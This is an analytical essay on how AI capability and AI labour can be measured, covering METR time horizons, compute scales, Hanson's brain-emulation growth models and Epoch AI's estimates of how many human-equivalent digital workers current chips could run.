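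The exponential growth in AI's time horizon may have more to do with people than with AI. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs multiplies as tasks get harder, and that a less able person takes a constant multiple of the time a more able one takes. METR found that its engineers were about ten times as fast as hired testers on tasks taken from METR's own code. The engineers already knew the code, so few people would call them ten times as capable. Yet if METR had used the engineers' times instead of the testers', the AI's horizon on those tasks would have been about a tenth as long.

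The required success rate can change how models rank. METR's *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, based on an earlier set of tasks, reported the longest 50% horizon METR had published until then. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 32 minutes.

### Measures with natural units

One reply is that time and money can be measured without a theory of intelligence. Vaintrob is more comfortable with quantities that exist outside the test, such as time horizons, the profits an agent earns, or how much faster people work with AI. A ten-hour horizon is ten times as long as a one-hour horizon. Lewis's objection applies only when someone infers from this that there is ten times the capability or usefulness.

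Linking the time horizon to usefulness requires a further assumption about how long the tasks in the economy take. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics*, supposes that the share of an industry's tasks taking longer than a given time is inversely proportional to that time. Each doubling of the horizon then halves the share of tasks that AI can't do. If the horizon doubled every six months, AI would go from being able to do half the tasks to 97% of them in two years. Barak calls the assumption rough and not really justified. If the share were instead inversely proportional to the square root of the time, the same rate of horizon growth would take four years to produce that change.

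Another reply is that a measure can guide a decision without measuring capability itself. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary, Anthropic used a version of the index in its risk evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. An ordinal scale is enough for a company that wants extra safeguards for any model stronger than a certain earlier one. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the index to detect a sudden acceleration caused by AI doing AI research. This requires a scale with equal steps, so Lewis's objection applies in full. Buyers can avoid the problem by asking about cost instead, for example by using the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and human workers make equal progress.

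Lewis doesn't treat capability as meaningless. He thinks people can often compare the sizes of gaps. For example, they can judge that the United States is closer to Iceland in democracy than to North Korea. He also notes that early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently. Theory and better instruments eventually produced a true temperature scale. Something similar could happen for AI, though measures of AI capability disagree far more than the thermometers did.

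### The logarithm of compute

Some writers think the logarithm of effective compute is a natural scale for capability. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that matches an old result with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold increase. As effective training compute grows, a model's score on a typical benchmark rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. These curves are roughly symmetrical and similar in width when plotted against the logarithm of compute, and a score rises from 10% to 90% with about a tenfold increase in compute. They are lopsided when plotted against compute itself, and much wider for harder benchmarks. These writers conclude that the logarithm gives the simplest description. Exponential growth in compute would then produce steady growth in intelligence, as the index's straight line suggests.

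Proponents also compare these curves with those for questions on human IQ tests, and estimate that an order of magnitude of effective compute corresponds to very roughly 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. This is an analogy between two sets of test curves, and can't be literally true of people, since two people 50 points apart don't have brains that differ tenfold in size or energy use.

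Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one axis to another, but a logarithmic scale has no natural zero, so the ratio between two scores depends on the unit. A model trained with 10^26 operations scores 26 and one trained with 10^24 scores 24, a ratio of 1.08. If we count in trillions of operations, the scores are 14 and 12, and the ratio is 1.17. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the logarithm gives at best an interval scale for intelligence. Effective compute itself is a ratio scale, but Lewis points out that ten times the effective compute doesn't imply ten times the capability. He gave a similar answer to a reader who proposed taking the logarithm of the time horizon because it produces a straight line. A straight line is convenient, but it doesn't show whether capability follows the horizon or its logarithm.

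### What a dollar figure measures

Lewis calls economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress, because they measure things people already care about. Dollars have a true zero and equal units, so an AI system that produces $200 of work a day produces twice as much value as one that produces $100. This comparison doesn't require assuming a curve, but inferring ability from value is a problem.

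The same ability can be worth very different amounts. If every insurer rents copies of an AI claims clerk, competition may cut the price of settling a claim by 90%, so each copy produces a tenth of the value it did before, with no loss of skill. Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in income. Zidane didn't run ten times as fast or kick ten times as hard as an ordinary professional, but most of football's rewards go to the winners. Likewise, if two coding systems cost the same and buyers can see that one makes slightly fewer errors, that one may get nearly all the sales.

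Large gains on a test can also have little effect on output. Lewis notes that horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of software engineers found, with many caveats, productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain. He compares the horizon to a footballer's sprint time, which affects the player's transfer fee but doesn't determine it.

A dollar figure therefore avoids the objection only as a ratio of value in a particular market at particular prices. The gaps per copy, per dollar and in total are all ratios of this kind, which are enough for an employer deciding whom to hire. Combining several markets into one ratio requires weights. Suppose a system does ten times as much work per dollar as a person on insurance claims, but a tenth as much on legal letters. The system does about five times as much per dollar overall for a firm that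 divides its spending equally between the two, but only about 9% more for a firm that spends 90% on letters.

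## An economy of brain-emulation workers

By assumption, a brain emulation is exactly as skilled as the person scanned. If an economy of emulations produced a thousand times as much as today's, the increase would have to come from the workers' number, speed and cost, the choice of people to copy, and the tools and factories built for them. Hanson has worked on this scenario since 1994, and his models show how much output a large supply of ordinary skill could add.

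### Copying until wages fall

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) considers a contract lawyer who has become an "upload", his term then for an emulation. Someone offers to make a copy of her, which would start with no money and a loan to pay for its computer. She agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. Suppose contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year, the loan costs $10,000 a year and she thinks life is worth living on $30,000 a year. Copying then makes sense at any wage above $40,000. Each copy competes for the same work, so wages fall to that level.

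Only a few uploads need to reason this way, because the willing ones can multiply until they fill the market. Their copies are already trained, so the population can grow as fast as factories build computers and lenders pay for them. Hanson expected that one person's copies would make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers, and that many of the previous lawyers would lose their jobs. Investors would choose capable people willing to work for low pay per unit of work, so a fast lawyer could charge more per hour than a slow one and still be chosen.

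In this scenario, total wealth rises while wealth per copy falls. Output per copy could fall too, even though the copies are as skilled as the original. When labour is cheap, employers hire more workers and buy less equipment for each one, so Hanson expected low-wage uploads to use fewer computers and other aids.

### The 1998 growth model

Hanson turned this reasoning into equations four years later. He announced the result on a mailing list in September 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, and later changed "Assuming" to "Given" in the title. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from a standard production function:

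Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour and M is ordinary computers. K is all other capital, including factories, roads and education. Each exponent is the percentage by which output rises when its input rises by 1%. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. They add up to less than one, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

Ordinary computers complement labour in this function, because adding computers raises what an extra worker can produce. To let machines replace workers as well, Hanson split labour into two parts, L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to do a person's job. At first the computer needed to run such a machine costs more than the machine could earn, so U is zero and wages rise with output per person. As computers get cheaper, running an artificial worker eventually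 becomes as profitable as any other use of a computer. Investors then build artificial workers, and wages must match the yearly rental of the computer that runs one:

wage = (interest rate + yearly rate of fall in computer prices) × price of the computer

The computer's owner has to earn interest and make up for the computer's falling value. If computer prices halve every two years (a continuous fall of about 35% a year) and investors want 50% interest, a computer costing $1,180 must earn about $1,000 a year. If interest rates stay steady, emulation wages also halve every two years. A mailing-list reader asked whether this assumed that the machines were slaves, and Hanson (1998) replied that it didn't. The wage is the same whether the emulation earns it to repay a loan or its owner collects it.

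The growth rate before the switch is

growth = (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth of general technology, n is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Hanson used 1% for a and 1.5% for n, and had computer prices halve every two years. The formula gives 4.3% a year. After the switch, investors can add labour as easily as computers, so the weight on human population growth moves to computer prices:

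growth = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

This gives 45% a year. The numerator is five times as large as before because cheaper computing now lowers the cost of all labour. The denominator is less than half its former size because more output pays for more workers, who produce more output.

| Case | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans supply labour | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines can do all human labour | 45% | 18 months |
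| Some jobs remain exclusively human (share 0.05) | 31% | 27 months |
| All three exponents 20% higher | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Computer prices stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

The first four cases are Hanson's, and the last two apply his formula to slower falls in computer prices. They show that machines able to do every human job don't produce rapid growth by themselves in this model. If computers stopped getting cheaper, output would rise to a higher level and then grow at about the same rate as before the machines arrived. The doubling time also depends heavily on the exponents, which nobody has measured for this kind of economy.

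The labour force grows even faster than output. At Hanson's main settings, the number of workers doubles about every ten months. After ten years there would be about 2,900 times as many workers and 90 times as much output, so output per worker would have fallen by a factor of 32. The economy would have grown by about 3.5 orders of magnitude if measured by workers, but by about two if measured by output.

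In Hanson's second version, computers take over jobs gradually, starting with those where the human advantage is smallest. Suppose jobs are ranked by that advantage, and it is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as one-quarter of the way up. If the price of computers halves every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year, computers could go from a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. By his equations, human wages would fall by a quarter over those four years, while output per person more than doubled. People could still grow richer if they owned a steady share of the capital. Their wages could also rise with output if buyers were willing to pay extra for work done by a real human.

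### What a trillion dollars hires

Cheaper computing lets a fixed budget hire more emulations. If $1,000 a year rents enough computing to run one emulation at ordinary human speed and working hours, a trillion dollars a year hires a billion of them. If a human worker with the same skill costs $50,000 a year, the gap in output per dollar between emulations and humans depends only on the price of renting the computing.

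| Yearly rental | Workers hired for $1 trillion | Gap per dollar over the human, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 20 million | 0 |
| $1,000 | 1 billion | 1.7 |
| $100 | 10 billion | 2.7 |
| $10 | 100 billion | 3.7 |

Each tenfold fall in the price of computing multiplies the amount of labour by ten, although no emulation becomes better at its job. At $100, the same trillion dollars pays for more emulations than the 3.6 billion people who now have jobs. At the rate of decline Hanson assumed, a fall from $1,000 to $100 takes between six and seven years.

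Running emulations faster mostly concentrates the same labour in fewer minds. An emulation running at ten times human speed does ten workers' jobs but needs about ten times the computing, so the number of working hours per dollar hardly changes. The extra speed does let one mind finish a long project sooner, without having to explain it to nine others. Hanson didn't expect this to matter much at first, because early emulations would have slow human colleagues and manage machinery built for human speeds.

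### Copying the best

In November 2008, during his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson described how such an economy might begin. Rival projects would race to build the first sane emulation and then to make it cheaper. He expected them to cut costs quickly by several orders of magnitude by leaving out needless detail, and then to make many small improvements. A project would start selling emulations once they cost much less than the wages of a profession some of whose members were available to scan. Regulators and customers might take months or years to accept them, and Hanson doubted that the leading project would be more than a year ahead of its rivals.

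Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, replied that this left out what the first project could do with its own emulations. The thousands of people who built the emulation would vary in ability, but the project could copy only the best of them. If a government gave it much of the nation's computing capacity, it could run millions of copies. Shulman imagined further gains producing the equivalent of tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns. He also suggested a million copies working at a thousand times human speed, which would do as much work in a month as one researcher would in 83 million years.

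Choosing the best workers to copy accounts for only a small part of such a multiple. If an insurer's best clerk settles 60 claims a day and its average clerk settles 40, replacing every clerk with a copy of the best one raises output by less than 0.2 orders of magnitude, while running a million copies at a thousand times human speed raises it by nine. Selection matters more in research, where very few people may be able to solve a given problem, but even there the person copied already exists.

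Shulman described the feedback with three quantities: knowledge (s), the number of researcher-years already spent on improving emulations; the amount of hardware (h); and efficiency (e), the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate h × e, and e rises with s. Shulman argued that steady doubling would require an exact relation between efficiency and knowledge, that growth would otherwise slow to a crawl or explode, and that ten times the hardware could cause the explosion.

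Shulman's conclusion depends on how efficiency responds to research. If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles at regular intervals for any fixed amount of hardware, and ten times the hardware makes each doubling take a tenth as long. If e rises with the square of s, growth speeds up without limit. If e rises only with the square root of s, each doubling takes longer than the last. He had no data on which relation would hold.

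Hanson objected that the project's own emulations would not be cheap labour, because the project would lose the rent it could have earned on each one it used for research. Shulman answered that only the first project would know how to run emulations cheaply, and that selling them could reveal the method. This part of the dispute matters more for who would own the economy than for how much it would produce.

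They also disagreed about whether copies would work well together. Shulman thought that millions of copies of one carefully chosen person would share aims more closely than the members of any human organization can, and that the project could restore them from saved versions if their values drifted. Hanson pointed out that twins fight and that people with the same ideology split into factions. If Shulman was right, a large group of copies would spend less on supervision and contracts than as many strangers would, and so produce more per worker, though neither estimated how much more.

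### Doubling in less than a month

Hanson's later growth figures are much higher than those of his 1998 model. His 2016 book, *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation), suggests that an economy of emulations might double in less than a month. It describes hot, crowded cities of emulations that run much faster than humans and work most of the time for near-subsistence wages. In this economy, employers copy whole teams together, and most emulations are temporary copies that do one short task before being deleted.

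An economy that doubles every 18 months takes about 45 years to grow by nine orders of magnitude, while one that doubles every month takes two and a half years, if no resource runs out first. The monthly rate is extrapolated from past eras, each of which had faster growth than the one before. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later version of the argument, in which Hanson predicts a transition lasting roughly a decade sometime in the next few centuries. The economy would then double every few months or faster, and the cause could be emulations or "more alien forms" of AI.

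A few past transitions are weak evidence for a particular growth rate. Hanson's 1998 paper cited an earlier projection of this kind, with a median prediction of a shift around 2025 to a doubling time of one to two years. The projection had wide uncertainty, but no such shift has happened. An economist reviewing *The Age of Em* (Econlib, 2016) also complained that, even granting that emulations are possible, the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". The 1998 paper's own result is easier to assess because a reader can change an exponent or a price trend and see how the result changes.

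### Minds better than any human

Yudkowsky mainly objected that Hanson had modeled an increase in human-level labour and left out minds more capable than any human. In a reply on the mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) called the outcome Hanson modeled a "Weak Singularity" and thought it improbable. He made the objection explicit in 2013. Hanson's equations treat computers as workers of a known skill, so they can't represent a machine smarter than every person, or one that designs a still smarter successor.

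In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that emulations couldn't stay at the human level for long, because anyone who understood an emulated brain well enough to make it a thousand times cheaper to run, without driving it insane, would also know enough to improve it. Hanson replied that the first emulations would probably include far more detail than they needed, and that engineers could remove the excess by trial and error without knowing how the brain thinks. This is a reasonable answer for the early savings, but it doesn't show that improving minds would remain infeasible. Hanson expected such improvements to be very hard to find, though he allowed that a much richer society might find them.

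In another exchange from 1998, a list member suggested that machines would do more than replace managers, because they would assess business plans faster and more thoroughly. Hanson gave a broader answer, that a fall in the price of computation already captured this without a new production function. A mind that does in one hour what an ordinary mind does in ten has the same economic effect as ordinary minds becoming ten times cheaper.

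That reply works whenever enough ordinary labour could do the same job, but not if a better mind can solve a problem that no number of emulations could. In that case, no price of computing would make the two equivalent. Hanson conceded something similar in his 1994 essay, writing that once people could build human-level AI at competitive cost or substantially redesign the brain, the age of uploads would be over and many of his conclusions might no longer apply.

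### What the totals take for granted

The largest multiples assume that everything else the workers need grows along with them. In Hanson's model, factories, roads and other ordinary capital have to double every 18 months, as output does. He assumed that producers could build new capital instantly and that it never wore out. If all other inputs stayed fixed, ten times as many workers would raise output by only about 80%, given his exponent of 0.25 for labour.

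Emulations would also need energy. In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagined uploads with bodies 7 millimetres tall, running about 260 times as fast as humans on 16 watts each. Billions could live and work in one high-rise with enough power and cooling. A billion would use 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. The 16-watt figure was based on nanomechanical computers that nobody has built. One emulation would need at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a 2026 estimate. At about 700 watts a chip, a billion such emulations would use some 2,000 times as much electricity as the world now generates.

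Someone must also buy the output. Hanson presented the scenario to a wider audience in 2008, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. In a discussion that June on Econlib (2008), a reader asked how the world's people could start spending twice as much within a month. The economist Arnold Kling replied that monthly doubling meant producing twice as much real stuff each month. This explains the claim but not who would buy the output. In the 1998 model, investors would buy most of it. At an interest rate of 50%, about 70% of output would go into new computers, factories and other capital to expand the economy.

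Copies must also remain as useful as the original. Having a thousand contract lawyers with the same training can be an advantage, since clients know what to expect. But Hanson thought a large family of copies might do worse in creative trades because its members would think alike. New workers also need time to learn each job, even if they read quickly. Joe Jenkins, the reader who had asked about slavery, wondered whether intelligent beings would tolerate seeing thousands of copies of themselves, but added that employers might need to find only one who was willing.

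Finally, the projected growth rate depends on borrowers repaying their loans and governments protecting property. Yudkowsky warned in a 1998 reply that changes this fast would shatter national economies and probably kill a significant fraction of humanity in wars. Hanson thought that emulations integrated into ordinary society would have little reason to revolt, and that conflict was much more likely if people segregated them. Whichever of them is right, a growth model that leaves out war can't show how likely its result is.

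### Competition from purpose-built AI

In 2008, some readers already thought emulations would never matter economically. Tim Tyler, for example, expected engineered minds to take the jobs instead. By 2026, rapid progress in AI had made this objection much stronger, and sceptics had estimated that an emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while running at no more than about five times human speed. An hour of human-speed thought would therefore cost at least $4,000 to $16,000, which is tens to hundreds of times what a person costs and orders of magnitude more than AI.

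At those prices, a trillion dollars would pay for about 31,000 to 125,000 full-time workers, compared with a billion workers in the earlier example. If computing costs halved every two years, closing that gap would take 26 to 30 years. Better algorithms could shorten that time, but they would probably make ordinary AI cheaper too.

The first human emulation also looks distant. The human brain has 86 billion neurons joined by about 170 trillion synapses, and scanning a whole brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist at that scale. Researchers would also have to learn how each part changes with experience. The most advanced whole-animal simulation, of a worm, reproduces basic movement but can't learn. Max Schons, who has studied the cost of brain emulation, estimated that the first human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest, with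 an error of 20 to 50 years.

Learning is a particular problem for the economic comparison. An emulation that couldn't form memories might behave normally for a few minutes, but it couldn't keep track of a claim from one day to the next. If it learned by slightly wrong rules, it might gradually become different from the original person, much as someone changes after years on a drug. Hanson's models define emulations as equal in skill to humans, but engineers would have to achieve that equality in a real emulation.

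The sceptics' case is strong on cost and timing, which makes emulations a poor forecast of who will do the work. It weakens Hanson's arithmetic less, because that applies to any worker that someone can copy and rent. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing can do all economically valuable work, and his summary of the results doesn't mention scanned brains. In his model, as in Hanson's, wages converge to the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, and output eventually becomes linear in computing and labour, without the diminishing returns that Hanson assumed.

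An economic comparison that replaces emulations with AI mainly loses the assumption of equal skill. Dividing a trillion dollars by the rental price of an emulated clerk gives a number of workers who can each do everything the original clerk could. For an AI system, the same division gives only a number of running copies. Converting that number into clerks requires measuring how much running time the AI needs to do a clerk's work, and it may be unable to do some of that work however long it runs.

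## Counting AI systems as human workers

A human-equivalent worker is the amount of AI running time that does the work of one human worker of a stated skill. Measuring AI labour in this unit lets researchers add it to the human labour force and put the total into a production function, mainly to study growth. Epoch AI argues that companies can double the number of AI chips in a year, which is impossible for the human population. If chips could do people's work, the labour force would grow as fast as factories could build chips.

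Two methods of counting AI systems as human workers divide the available computing power by the amount needed to match one worker. One bases that amount on estimates of the human brain's computing power. The other bases it on how much computation an AI model uses for a task that takes a person a known time.

### Dividing by a brain

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second for matching the brain. One method counts signals between neurons. A brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Reproducing each signal's effect might take 1 to 100 operations, which gives the full range. In a summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith reports consulting more than 30 experts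 and thinks 10^15 operations a second is more likely than not to be enough. The estimate covers only hardware, and nobody has written software that would use the hardware as well as a brain uses its neurons.

The range alone makes any headcount uncertain by a factor of 10,000. The table below applies the range to 10^25 operations a day, Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI could use to run its models in autumn 2025. The cost column uses a hardware price from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023).

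| Operations a second per brain | Brains OpenAI could run | Yearly cost of one |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 12 million | $150 |
| 10^14 | 1.2 million | $1,500 |
| 10^15 | 116,000 | $15,000 |
| 10^16 | 12,000 | $150,000 |
| 10^17 | 1,200 | $1.5 million |

Erdil and Besiroglu took the middle row and asked how fast an economy could grow if a digital worker cost $15,000 and did the work of an average American. Their production function is

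Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where L includes both human and digital workers, K is other capital and A, the level of technology, stays fixed. The economy saves a share s of its output and spends it on digital workers, at c dollars each, and on capital. With American figures for labour and capital, output grows by more than 30% a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

At $15,000 a worker, saving 20% of output is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. In Hanson's 1998 model, the economy grew quickly only while computers kept getting cheaper. In this model it grows quickly even at constant prices, because the exponents add up to one, while Hanson's added up to less than one. Doubling the workers and the capital therefore doubles output, which pays for the next doubling.

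The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that, at 2023 prices, such growth looks unlikely in that case. They also leave out the cost of robot bodies and the effect of rising demand on chip prices, and they don't strongly endorse the conclusion.

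Another problem is that $15,000 appears to be the yearly cost of running a worker, while the model requires the price of adding one to the workforce. Erdil and Besiroglu's example chip costs $30,000, uses $30,000 of electricity over three years, and does 1.6 × 10^15 operations a second at the assumed 40% of its peak speed. One worker's share is therefore $37,500 for three years, which makes the required saving rate 38%. They note that the rate would double if workers and capital wore out by 30% a year, which is about right for a chip that lasts three years. That would raise the rate to as much as 76%, well above the 40% they cite from East Asian history.

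Cheaper hardware has since reduced the requirement. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an August 2026 Epoch AI estimate that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. Three years at that rate would cut the price of an AI worker to about $11,000 and the required saving rate, allowing for hardware wear, to about a third. The argument was probably too optimistic for 2023 but is more plausible at 2026 prices, if the 10^15 figure is right and the software exists.

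### Dividing by a task

Epoch AI's October 2025 count does not use the brain estimate. It starts with OpenAI's chips, whose combined peak computing power Epoch estimated to equal that of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. About 44% of this capacity, equivalent to 480,000 H100s, ran models for users, and the rest was used for research and training. Chips that run models work far below their peak speed, so Epoch assumed they ran at 5% to 30% of it, which gives the 10^25 operations a day.

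The next step converts operations into tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of GPT-5, so Epoch guessed that the model uses 50 to 300 billion of its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token, at two operations per parameter. That implies 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on usage, falls within that range. ChatGPT was handling perhaps 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers, that comes to 20 trillion tokens. Epoch combined the two approaches to get a median of 19 trillion.

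The hardest step is deciding how many tokens make up a day of human work. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But a token of human thought may not be equivalent to a token from GPT-5, so Epoch also made an estimate using METR's software tasks. GPT-5 typically needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day of work.

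| Basis for one human day | Tokens | Workers from 19 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 79 million |
| METR tasks, low token use | 800,000 | 24 million |
| METR tasks, high token use | 8 million | 2.4 million |

Combining these estimates gave a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. This interval spans almost three orders of magnitude and is only modestly narrower than the brain estimate's, which spans four.

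The median is about 60 times the 116,000 brains that the same computing would run at 10^15 operations a second. (Epoch gives the ratio as 500, which doesn't match its own figures.) Part of the difference arises because the brains run all day and the workers only eight hours. The rest arises because GPT-5 does METR's tasks with less computing than the brain estimate assumes. On Epoch's figures, it uses roughly 3 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 operations for each second a person would have worked, which is near or below the bottom of Carlsmith's range. This doesn't show that Carlsmith's estimate is too high, because a brain also has to see, walk and learn, whereas the METR comparison uses only tasks that GPT-5 can do.

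The token counts also explain Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 could do an engineer's hour of debugging for $1 to $10. At $10 per million tokens, an eight-hour day of this work would cost $8 to $80.

If each digital worker produced as much as the world's average worker, 7 million of them would produce about $230 billion a year. That is 10^11.4 dollars, compared with 10^14.1 for the world economy, so the gap in total output is 2.7 orders of magnitude. Across Epoch's interval, the gap ranges from 1.1 to 4 orders of magnitude. Epoch concluded that a workforce of this size couldn't cause explosive growth even if AI could fully replace people. But by Epoch's rough count, the leading AI companies together employ about 10,000 people. Seven million digital workers would outnumber them by 2.8 orders of magnitude, so the effect could be much larger if companies assigned them all to AI research.

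### Hours, speed and copies

A count of running copies needs two adjustments before it becomes a count of workers:

workers = copies × (AI hours / human hours) × relative speed

Each of the insurer's 200 copies settles 20 claims a day and a clerk settles 40, so the copies have a relative speed of one half and count as 100 clerks. If each copy takes eight hours to settle its 20 claims, running the copies around the clock makes them equal to 300 clerks. Doubling their speed as well makes them equal to 600.

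These multipliers are easy to apply twice. Epoch divided a full day's tokens by the tokens in an eight-hour workday, so its figure of 7 million workers already accounts for the extra hours and any speed advantage. Li and Bye counted running sessions, so they had to adjust for hours, as would anyone counting brains.

As with emulations, extra speed usually means fewer copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that serves many requests at once. In the simplest version of the model, with short requests, the time to write 1,000 tokens for each of B users is

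time = 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

for up to about 870 users. Most of that time goes on moving the model's parameters out of memory, which the rack must do however few users it has. Cutting the number of users from 870 to 100 makes each answer only 1.4 times as fast but reduces the rack's total output by 84%. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* imagines AI workers that think sixty times as fast as people. That adds 1.8 orders of magnitude per copy, but on a fixed stock of chips it adds nothing to the total unless the hardware or software also improves.

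Reducing the compute needed to run each AI worker increases the total number. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, starts its example with 10 million digital workers. Better algorithms have let the same chips run about three times as many copies each year. If AI researchers made three years of such progress in one, the same chips would run 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as many copies, or 270 million. Doubling the number of chips the next year would raise the total to 540 million. The gap with the 3.6 billion people at work would shrink from 2.6 orders of magnitude to 0.8, mostly because of better algorithms.

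The threefold rate is a stand-in, because it comes from estimates of how much less computing a model needs for training. 80,000 Hours notes that the price of running a model of fixed ability has fallen much faster, although shrinking profit margins may account for some of this. Both trends apply to a fixed level of ability, so if a company always runs its newest and largest model, the number of copies may stay the same or even fall.

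Running more copies of an AI system also affects how much each one earns. 80,000 Hours suggests that a chip costing $2 an hour could bring in $20 or $200 an hour if it did a knowledge worker's job. In the same article, it expects billions of AI workers to be available eventually for tens of cents an hour. Both could be true, but only at different times, so the billions of later workers can't be valued at the earlier $20 or $200 an hour.

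### Chips and prices in late 2026

OpenAI's computing power has grown quickly since Epoch made its estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with about half of the year's computing used to run models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that it will roughly quadruple again in 2026. If so, and if the split stayed the same, OpenAI would end the year with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents for running models, seven times the number in the original estimate. That would be enough for about 50 million digital workers of GPT-5's ability, narrowing the gap with the human workforce from 2.7 orders of magnitude to 1.9.

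Epoch estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of them were running. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach about 50 million by the end of 2026. If every chip ran emulated brains at Erdil and Besiroglu's speeds, there would be about 80 million emulated brains, assuming each needs 10^15 operations a second. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for that requirement, the number runs from 800,000 to 8 billion.

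Li's headline figure is larger because it measures how many AI agents the chips can serve at once, which also depends on memory and the links between chips. By this measure, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), one of Nvidia's GB300 chips is worth eight of its older H200s, though in a test with the model Kimi K3 it delivered only about half the predicted output. Counting operations alone may therefore have understated the growth in digital workers by about a quarter of an order of magnitude in one year. Epoch expects growth to slow because the next generation of chips should bring a gain of only about 2.2 times.

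The length of the text a model has to process matters even more. *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of world capacity at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second from short requests but only 500 million from very long ones. Using METR's token counts, that is equivalent to 200 million to 2 billion human workers for short requests and 5 to 50 million for long ones. The lower range is probably more realistic, because agents that work for hours accumulate long texts.

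Renting a chip for an hour cost about 30% more in May 2026 than at the start of the year, because demand exceeded supply. But the cost of a given piece of work has kept falling, because newer chips do more in an hour and newer models need less computing for the same result. An AI worker as capable as last year's therefore costs an employer less than it did a year ago, though the best model available may not.

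### What the count assumes

Epoch's figure covers only tasks the system can do, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs. If AI could do a fifth of the tasks in every office job, 7 million digital workers could do that fifth for 35 million employees, who would all still have other work to do. The calculation also counts every token as useful, although some are used in failed attempts and someone has to find the failures.

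The count also depends on which humans are the standard. If Epoch AI had used METR's own engineers, who were about ten times as fast as hired testers on code they knew, the same tokens would have replaced about a tenth as many workers. With a higher standard, the count may fall to zero. None of the six models Epoch tested on its own work in November 2026 was good enough to be an employee there, and adding copies wouldn't have changed that.

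Corporate use offers a rough check on the conversion from tokens to workers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch converts to about 1 million tokens of output per person per day. That is equivalent to four digital workers per employee if the conversion is based on the speed of human thought, or between an eighth of a worker and one and a quarter if it is based on METR's tasks. METR's studies of software engineers, none of them specific to Meta, found small productivity effects, which make the task-based conversion look much more realistic, especially at its lower end.

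Finally, the count assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much useful work. This is reasonable for a few thousand copies with separate bugs to fix. But the world has only about 30 million software engineers, and METR's tasks measure skill at software and closely related work. Fifty million digital workers would have to find most of their work in other fields, where nobody has measured how many tokens replace a day of human labour. They would also need other inputs. A headcount also doesn't show whether many of them could replace one much better engineer. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives separate figures for copies, speed and quality.

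## Whether many ordinary workers equal one better one

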